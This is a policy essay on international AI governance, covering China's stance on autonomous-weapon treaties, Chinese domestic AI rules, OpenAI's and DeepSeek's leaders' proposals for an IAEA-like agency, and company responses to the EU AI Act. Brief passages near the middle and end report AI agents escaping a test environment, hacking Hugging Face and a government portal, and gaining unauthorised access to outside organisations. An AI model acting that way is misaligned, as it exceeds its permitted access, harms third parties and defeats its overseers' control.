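China has supported a treaty on autonomous weapons for longer than it has had a general policy on governing AI. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, written for a 2016 review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, China doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate. It also argued that governments' own legal reviews of new weapons were not enough, because they vary between countries and have "no binding legal force". This is a good argument for treaties in general, and it applies equally to voluntary reviews of AI models.

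China proposed a binding protocol like the 1995 one that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. China joined that protocol in 1998. A Chinese company had been marketing such a weapon, so China has accepted a legal limit on something its own industry could make.

Its position on autonomous weapons became narrower in 2018. It said that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development, and it proposed a definition with five features, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes as "somewhat narrow":

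- The weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities through contact with its surroundings.

China (2022) used the same five features in a working paper that separates "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones and supports a legal ban on the unacceptable kind. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, interprets the paper in its *CCW Report* as meaning that a weapon would need all five features to count as unacceptable. Canada objected that the emphasis on lethality could leave non-lethal weapons outside the ban.

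An acceptable weapon could have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as people could suspend it at any time and its use complied with the laws of war. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets could therefore remain legal if people could switch it off. The ban would cover weapons that both killed indiscriminately and could not be stopped. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not call back.

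The laser protocol covered a weapon that at least one company was selling, but it is hard to name any existing weapon with all five features China lists. China could answer that the laser protocol was narrow too, since it does not ban lasers that blind people by accident, and that a narrow ban is easier to agree on.

China has also put off a binding instrument without setting a date. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, quotes a 2024 Chinese statement supporting such an instrument "when conditions are ripe". China meant that countries must first agree on definitions and on what the instrument would cover, and it repeated the condition at the UN in October 2025. It wants to keep the talks in the convention's expert group, which includes the major military powers and works by consensus, so any of them, including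 China, can block the agreement that China says must come first.

The following month, China's *Working paper* (2025) praised the convention as a platform for agreeing on "possible recommendations on options" for these weapons, which falls far short of negotiating a ban. In December, China abstained on the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons.

China's stated position is more open to a treaty on autonomous weapons than that of the United States or Russia. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from those two countries kept the Geneva conference that November from agreeing to negotiate one. As long as they refuse, China does not have to show how much it would accept.

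### The summits on military AI

Governments have also discussed military AI outside the UN, at a series of summits called REAIM. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The call was a short, non-binding appeal for responsible use.

In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed but also non-binding "blueprint for action" that covered risk assessment and human control. China did not endorse it. Its foreign ministry said that China would stay constructive, but did not explain what it objected to in the text. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration. China and the United States did not.

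China's record on military AI therefore became less cooperative as the texts became more specific. This may also be because American allies organised the summits and China prefers the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly. But China also abstained in committee on the General Assembly's resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. It has accepted the underlying principle, though. Xi agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (中国网, 2026).

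The Chinese government's papers on military AI set out broad principles. In 2021 it asked countries, especially large ones, not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022) summarises a later paper in which the government warned that misuse of AI could violate human rights and disrupt legal systems. An army could believe it was following these principles without giving up any system it had planned.

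### Inspection, computing power and superintelligence

Treaty proposals for frontier AI often include foreign inspectors, a ban on superintelligence, or a cap on the computing power used in training. Xi and Ma mentioned none of these in their speeches, and none appear in the reports of Fu's remarks.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of the American company Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development and cooperation with China, while also asking the United States to keep its chip restrictions. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook". In the quoted remark, the ministry did not reject the idea of a joint slowdown, and any Chinese government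 would probably have objected to a plan that slowed China more than the United States. But the ministry did not propose a version that China could accept.

Chinese state media do discuss loss of control over AI. The October 2026 television report described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, and it carried Geoffrey Hinton's argument that no country wants AI to take over. Its other examples were also American, including a CNN story about a US military chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo and nearly caused a boarding. The report did not suggest that a Chinese company might need limits.

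China already admits international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and to selected nuclear sites under its voluntary agreement with the IAEA. Inspections of AI developers would be harder for it to accept, because the same data centres may serve the armed forces, the security services and ordinary companies.

### Rules inside China

Chinese AI companies already have legal duties at home. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people need a safety assessment and a filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this covers most chatbots, and a company needs approval before launching one. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

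A 2024 technical standard set out how companies should test their models for this process. It listed 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The standard put political content first and mostly covered what a chatbot says, so a model could pass even if it was very good at designing cyberattacks.

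The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a much more powerful system for internal use without filing it under these rules. The ethics review rules that took effect in December 2023 cover more of the development process. They require outside experts to re-examine some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger safety or health.

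Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's data. The AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers more extreme dangers. Its first version warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

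| Chinese rule | Legal force at home | What it could become in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and filing of public AI services | Binding | A duty to test and register models before release, with tests for dangerous capabilities in place of political ones |
| Ethics review of certain research | Binding | A duty to review risky projects during development |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Binding | A common labelling standard, which would not limit capabilities |
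| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | A shared list of severe risks, to which governments would have to add thresholds |

Pre-release testing is the most promising of these for an agreement on frontier AI, because China already has officials and procedures for it. Labelling would be easier to agree on but would do little about the most dangerous systems. In either case, China would have to accept a new duty to other governments, which now have no right to see a company's test results.

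### Promises by Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for misuse, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese and Western companies were converging on such promises.

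In Seoul that May, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, had promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. The alliance's commitments did not include this important limit on development and deployment. They are voluntary, but a research institute under China's industry ministry runs much of the alliance's work, so signatories have more reason to take them seriously than they would commitments made through an ordinary trade association.

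Moonshot went beyond a general promise in October 2026, when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still far above the previous model's 33%.

Leaving knowledge out of a model's training suits a company that publishes its weights, because users can often remove trained refusals but would have to teach the model what it never learned. They can still do that with further training, and Moonshot cannot recall the weights it published in November. Moonshot apparently used this method voluntarily, and nothing obliges it to do so again with its next model or requires its competitors to follow.

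### What Chinese researchers say about red lines

Some Chinese scientists have asked for much firmer limits than their government has. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and Xue Lan, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, joined Western scientists in a statement on red lines. They said that no AI system should help build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At a meeting in the same series in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and Western scientists called for red lines that outsiders could verify. That month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the safety group Concordia AI published a framework that proposed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

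These researchers do not speak for the state. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, speaking as an invited expert, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI could pose a risk of human extinction. Zhang Jun, who spoke for China at the same meeting, did not go that far. Xue and the Shanghai laboratory are closer to policymaking. The government's framework warned of self-copying AI six months after the Beijing statement, which suggests that officials were at least reading the same arguments.

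Retired officials are another imperfect guide to the government's position. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security forum in Beijing in September 2026 that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. He would be unlikely to say so there if the leadership strongly disagreed. However, he was supporting dialogue, a much smaller step than accepting red lines.

### Is China readier than the United States to be bound?

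China is more willing than the United States to support a UN process on AI and, in principle, a binding instrument. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI outright, whereas Xi wants a global framework "at an early date". Unlike US federal law, Chinese law also regulates chatbots before their release.

That advantage largely disappears when a text would restrain China's own armed forces. China abstained in votes on nuclear command and autonomous weapons in which the United States voted no, but the United States endorsed the Seoul blueprint on military AI and China did not. Neither government has publicly offered to cap its own frontier models.

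Sceptics say that as long as the United States refuses to negotiate, China can praise global rules without having to accept any, and gain support among developing countries. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) presents Xi's speech as a vision of AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance.

This is mostly right about the speeches but wrong about China's domestic rules, which delay products and cost companies money. Yet the government imposed those rules for its own reasons, including political control, so they do not show that it would accept similar burdens in return for American restraint. The laser protocol is better evidence that China will sometimes accept a limit that requires it to give up something real, if small.

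A cap on training might suit China for a time, because a cap near the current frontier would restrict American companies first. Chinese companies trail the American leaders by some months and are short of advanced chips. That makes it harder to attribute China's silence on such a cap solely to the burden on its own companies. China may fear that a cap would make the American lead permanent, or that foreign inspectors would learn too much about its data centres. Asking China to let foreign experts see the results of the safety tests it already requires would be a more informative test.

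## OpenAI's proposal of an IAEA for superintelligence

American AI companies have gone further than the US or Chinese government in proposing limits on frontier AI that would apply to themselves. OpenAI made the best-known of these proposals in *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and then-chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. OpenAI left the idea out of its main policy papers in 2025 and revived it in 2026, mostly in versions that would give the agency weaker powers.

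### What OpenAI proposed in 2023

The three men used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. They thought AI could conceivably outperform experts in most fields within ten years.

The agency would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could:

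- inspect systems;
- require audits;
- test whether a developer was meeting safety standards;
- restrict how widely the developer deployed a system;
- set the level of security the developer had to maintain.

OpenAI's proposal gave no figure for the threshold and no penalty for failing a test. It suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which would help an agency find the projects it was meant to supervise. Under the proposal, the agency would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and individual countries would decide questions such as what a chatbot may say.

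Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could create a joint project for existing developers to join, or the developers, backed by the agency, could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year. The second option is an early version of what is now called pacing.

Companies and open-source projects could build models below the threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", which implies that OpenAI expected licences or audits above it. The three also wrote that the risks of "today's systems" were comparable to those of other internet technologies, so in OpenAI's view GPT-4 was exempt.

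All five powers would have applied to OpenAI once it trained a model above the threshold. OpenAI was openly trying to build such models, so it was proposing a duty for itself as well as its rivals. But the duty would begin only after governments had created the agency and someone had set the threshold. OpenAI suggested that, until then, companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then impose them. It did not name any part that it would adopt or a date for doing so.

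The post also argued against trying to stop superintelligence, because this would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. The agency would face a similar difficulty, because it would have to find every project above its threshold. At first it would need to watch only a few very large data centres, but many more as training became cheaper.

### Altman's testimony and the omissions of 2025

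On 16 May 2023, six days before the post, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models, with the power to revoke licences. Congress could have created such a licensing duty without waiting for any other country. Altman also mentioned the IAEA as a precedent for doing this internationally. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) reports that he called regulation "urgent".

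OpenAI's March 2025 submission for Trump's AI Action Plan did not mention the international agency, although the government had asked for advice on topics including governance and international collaboration. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed a federal partnership that companies would join "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" (Lehane, 2025). Participating companies would be shielded from state laws on frontier model security.

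Most of the obligations in the submission would have fallen on other countries. Lehane wanted to bar China from American AI systems and to coordinate "global bans" on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips. Allies would join a "Compact for AI" with common standards for protecting data centres. Lehane treated China purely as a competitor to defeat, although an inspectorate for superintelligence would be of little use without it.

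In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be "disastrous". This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 request for licensing, which is a form of government approval, unless he thought by then that only models far beyond those of 2025 should need a licence.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) restored some of the international element. OpenAI wrote that if superintelligence arrived unusually fast, developers would probably have to work closely with the executive branches of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It did not propose a new agency. It wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" for models about as capable as those of the time, and doubted that "typical regulation" could do much about superintelligence.

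### The agency returns in 2026

Altman revived the comparison at the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, the day before Kratsios rejected global governance there. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and reports that he said such a body would especially need to be able to act rapidly. The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* reports that he also said safeguards were needed "urgently" and that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

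This proposal was more tentative than the one in 2023, when OpenAI thought an agency "likely". The emphasis had also moved from inspection to coordination, which Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* also emphasises in its summary of the passage.

In May, Lehane said that countries "including China" might take part in a global body. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about that month's US–China summit, and that the body could resemble the IAEA. His remarks differed considerably from his submission 14 months earlier.

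Altman and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, went further in June in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). The essay said there should "ultimately" be an international organisation that enables the world to slow frontier development when necessary. It also planned to speed up OpenAI's own research. It set the company the goal of building an automated AI researcher, and expected AI to be doing a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. It argued that research on alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) can keep up only if AI helps with it.

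The company's blueprint for a US federal law, published the same month, gave the regulator much less power than the international authority OpenAI proposed in 2023, which would have been able to restrict deployment. The government's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI also described the United States as well placed to shape global governance, because its government has classified intelligence and secure computing facilities that no company can match.

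Altman then took a similar idea to other governments. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit on 17 June he suggested an international forum on standards, possibly led by the United States. Two weeks later he described the forum in the *Financial Times*, saying it would set accepted standards, analyse risks impartially and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He said it could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", so it would cover OpenAI. The IAEA was now one of three models for the proposal, alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

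Altman's offer of technology to countries that follow the rules resembles the NPT, which offers nuclear cooperation in return for restraint. But under his proposal, countries would depend on American companies for the technology, and their duties would depend on standards set in a forum led by the United States.

OpenAI narrowed the idea furthest in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026. It asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards, which "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Each government would decide whether to put them into law. The standards could cover how to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, when automated research should trigger human review, and how to report incidents. The work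 would build on a network of AI safety institutes in the United States and ten other countries, which do not include China.

Two days later, Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October he told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI. A company that was not sure of being that firm might prefer even a strict inspectorate.

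On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman returned to the 2023 idea of limiting capabilities. They proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The 2023 post had at least proposed an inspectorate to check compliance.

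### Hassabis's three institutions and the other companies

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed three international bodies. DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) describes two of them, a research centre for AGI modelled on CERN and an oversight body like the IAEA. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded by treaty in the 1950s and still fund together. The third body would be a sort of technical UN, through which many countries would decide how to use the resulting AGI systems.

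A CERN for AGI would change more than OpenAI's proposed agency, which would supervise companies that went on competing. It would move the last and most dangerous stage of the work into a shared laboratory, which would reduce the incentive to race. For this to work, Google and its competitors would have to give up their most valuable research, or at least not run rival projects. CERN did not require this of any company, because none was trying to make money from particle collisions.

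At the Paris summit in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that such agreement was getting harder. That June he called international cooperation essential but "looking quite difficult", according to an AFP report in Aletihad. When an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked whether he would support a pause if every other major company joined, he replied, "I think so" (reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Such a pause would be reciprocal, but no single company could meet that condition on its own.

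By July 2026, Hassabis was proposing to start with the United States alone. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asked it to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown, and international standards would ideally follow.

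This plan is less international than Hassabis's earlier one but would create a binding duty sooner, because American law could impose it on Google, OpenAI and any Chinese company that wanted American customers. Hassabis told Axios that he had briefed the Trump administration and that "the noises I've been hearing are very positive" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He wanted the body running by the end of the year.

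Anthropic has also supported the idea of an international watchdog, according to SiliconANGLE. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more definite about domestic law. Axios reports that he wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block unsafe models. He is asking for a stronger regulator than the other two chief executives are.

In May 2023, Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest outside investor, called for a licensing system for the most capable models. In 2024 it published studies of international institutions, including the IAEA and CERN, and drew lessons from them but did not propose copying any of them. Meta does not appear to have backed an agency. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, argued that fears of superintelligence were premature and that Meta's competitors were using those fears to obtain rules that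 would protect their position.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Altman argued in the *Financial Times* that rivals have governed dangerous technology together before, citing the United States and the Soviet Union, which both joined the IAEA during the Cold War. But the agency had no authority over their weapons, and the number of nuclear warheads in the world grew from about 6,000 when it opened in 1957 to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986.

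OpenAI's 2023 agency would have had several powers that the IAEA lacks.

| Subject | OpenAI's proposed agency | The IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| What it would track | Computing power, energy use and model capability | Uranium, plutonium and other nuclear material |
| Whom it would inspect | Every project above the threshold | Non-nuclear-weapon states, and sites that the five nuclear-weapon states offer |
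| Safety standards | Would test developers for compliance | Publishes standards, but national regulators license reactors |
| Limits on the most dangerous systems | Could restrict deployment | Has no power over the weapons of the five |

OpenAI's threshold would apply to "any effort", American or Chinese, which partly answers the objection that the NPT treats states unequally. But applying it to everyone also makes the agency harder to create. The United States accepted the IAEA in part because the agency could not restrict the American arsenal, whereas OpenAI was asking the United States to accept restrictions on its leading companies.

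The physical differences are at least as important. The IAEA works largely by accounting. Inspectors use eight kilograms as the rough amount of plutonium a bomb needs, and they compare a country's records with what they can weigh, seal and film. Plutonium is hard to make, and using some in one place leaves less for another. A model's weights are a file, so a thief can copy them at almost no cost and the owner still has the original.

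SiliconANGLE notes that inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but that outsiders can see little of frontier training, which makes it much harder to tell whether a company is following the rules. The same data-centre chips can also be used to train a dangerous model one week and to answer customers' questions the next.

Supporters of an agency reply that it could count the chips instead, since few companies make them. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. That makes large projects hard to hide, which is why OpenAI wanted to track computing power and energy.

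Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to know what they are used for, and researchers have proposed ways to check. In a 2023 design by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would check that snapshots from a random sample of chips matched it. This would make it hard for a company to hide a large training run among ordinary work. The method requires suitable chips and a register of who owns them, and neither exists on the scale an agency would need.

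Falling costs are a harder problem for the proposal's defenders. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI estimated that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that November it raised the estimate to 40-fold. These figures are for using models, but training has also become more efficient. To catch the same capabilities, an agency would have to keep lowering any threshold based on computing power, and would end up inspecting far more sites. Hassabis told Axios in July 2026 that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. Counting chips would not help once anyone could download such a model. Because an agency could not contain the most dangerous systems permanently, the strongest case for one is that it could delay them at the frontier while governments prepare.

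The IAEA also got its powers from governments, which granted them gradually. States founded it in 1957 mainly to promote nuclear energy. It began inspecting all civilian nuclear material in a country only under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, and it sought wider access after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. Supporters of Altman's forum can take some encouragement from how a weak body became stronger, but that took decades, and Altman and Hassabis both expect to have far less time.

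An expert report for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly was cautious about an agency for similar reasons. According to The Millennium Project's (2026) summary, the report recommended only a feasibility study of a UN agency for AGI, because AGI would be far more complex to manage than nuclear energy. It also proposed a framework convention and a system for certifying safe AGI.

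### Whether the proposal served to defer regulation

Critics suspect that OpenAI calls for international rules in the distant future to avoid national rules sooner. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that some described the company's policy ideas of April 2026 as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". They were criticising a wider programme on the economy and superintelligence, but the charge also fits parts of the agency proposal. In 2023 OpenAI wanted strict rules for systems that did not yet exist, but no licences or audits for the ones it was selling. In 2025, under a US government that disliked regulation, it dropped the agency proposal and asked for protection from state laws.

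The trend since then also supports the critics. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that AI was closer to "80% of the way to an AI researcher" than to 20%. If OpenAI had been sincere about a threshold, one would expect its proposals to become stricter as its models approached that threshold. Instead, it went from proposing an authority that could restrict deployment to proposing standards that governments could ignore. OpenAI could reply that the Trump administration would have rejected an inspectorate outright, and that weak standards were the most it could realistically get.

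There is also good evidence that OpenAI did not intend the proposal to delay national regulation. Altman asked Congress for licences in the same month as the post. In September 2026 Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules for the most capable models and for states to keep legislating until Congress acted. He endorsed four California bills, wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some that it had not endorsed before, and described voluntary industry standards as a complement to mandatory ones. Two months earlier, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, had presented state laws as groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. On this account, national rules come first and do not need to wait for an international agreement.

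OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI did limit itself in this case, but it did so voluntarily and could end the pause at any time.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the standards plan that the companies took to the G7 "obviously self-serving" but urged governments to accept it and make it enforceable. This is sensible, because a government can write rules into law without knowing why a company offered to accept them. The evidence for deliberate delay is mixed, and stronger for 2025 than for 2023 or late 2026. But none of OpenAI's international proposals in those years contained a duty that the company would have to meet before governments acted.

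## How AI companies respond to laws that already bind them

The European Union's AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, and a California law on frontier models has been in force since January 2026. Although neither law is a treaty, how frontier companies respond to them is better evidence of how they would treat a treaty than their support for an agency that does not exist.

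### The Seoul commitments

The main companies made promises before they had legal duties, and 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* adds several from the Gulf and Asia, including China's Zhipu. xAI also signed, but DeepSeek did not. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

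Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below a threshold. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it measured those risks before the Paris summit nine months later. But each company chose its own threshold, so it could keep the first promise by setting one that no model was likely to reach. The commitments gave no government a right to inspect or penalise a company.

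Only some companies kept their promise to publish frameworks. Twenty had signed it, but in March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, an American group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

The companies had been slower to keep an earlier promise that involved outsiders. At Bletchley in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access. When the magazine asked the British government whether it would make the commitments mandatory, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Handing an unreleased model to a government is much harder than publishing a document, so the delay over access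 is more revealing than the companies' record on publishing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models began a year later. They must all document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

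The Act calls these dangers "systemic risks". It presumes that a model poses them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The developer of a model above the threshold must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold does not limit how powerful a model a company may build.

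Companies outside the EU have the same duties under the EU AI Act if they supply the European market. Zhang Ying, in an analysis for the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), explains that the Act exempts fully open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risks. This matters for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish the weights of many of their models.

The Act describes these duties in general terms. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice with more specific measures, in a process that involved nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The code came out on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

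Signing the code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Companies also had a commercial reason to sign, because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company welcomed duties it would have had anyway.

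### Who signed the code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Google signed but warned that parts of the EU's AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

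xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety chapter. In a statement that The Decoder quotes, the company accepted that part of the code promotes AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". It still has to meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. A company can reasonably object to a guide to a law that adds duties legislators never approved, but Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. The Trump administration sided with the companies and, Bertuzzi reports, accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign.

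No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list. Zhang Ying describes Chinese companies as under pressure from both Europe and Beijing. Staying out of European codes raises their compliance costs and gives them less say in the rules. But if they commit to the European market, Beijing might restrict the export of their most advanced model weights. Zhang is an outside analyst, and the companies may simply see little benefit in signing.

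| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code: safety chapter | EU code: transparency and copyright chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed, with criticism of the Act |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Refused |
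| Zhipu | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Not listed | Not listed |

Meta promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and a year later it refused to sign a European code that asks for one. It may have preferred a promise that no regulator could use against it, although the code is also longer and far more detailed than the Seoul text. However, according to Zhang Ying, Meta was among about 190 organisations that signed a separate European code in 2026 on labelling AI-generated content. That code does not cover how a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

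### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer for breaking these rules. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

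The power to evaluate a model gives outsiders a legal means of gaining access to a private company, which the Seoul commitments did not. An EU regulation on these evaluations came into force on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the regulation as covering how a developer must give access to its model and how the Commission chooses independent experts to examine it.

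The Commission has few staff to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Agence Europe reported earlier that year that 40 of the 140 people in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, worked on safety.

That summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

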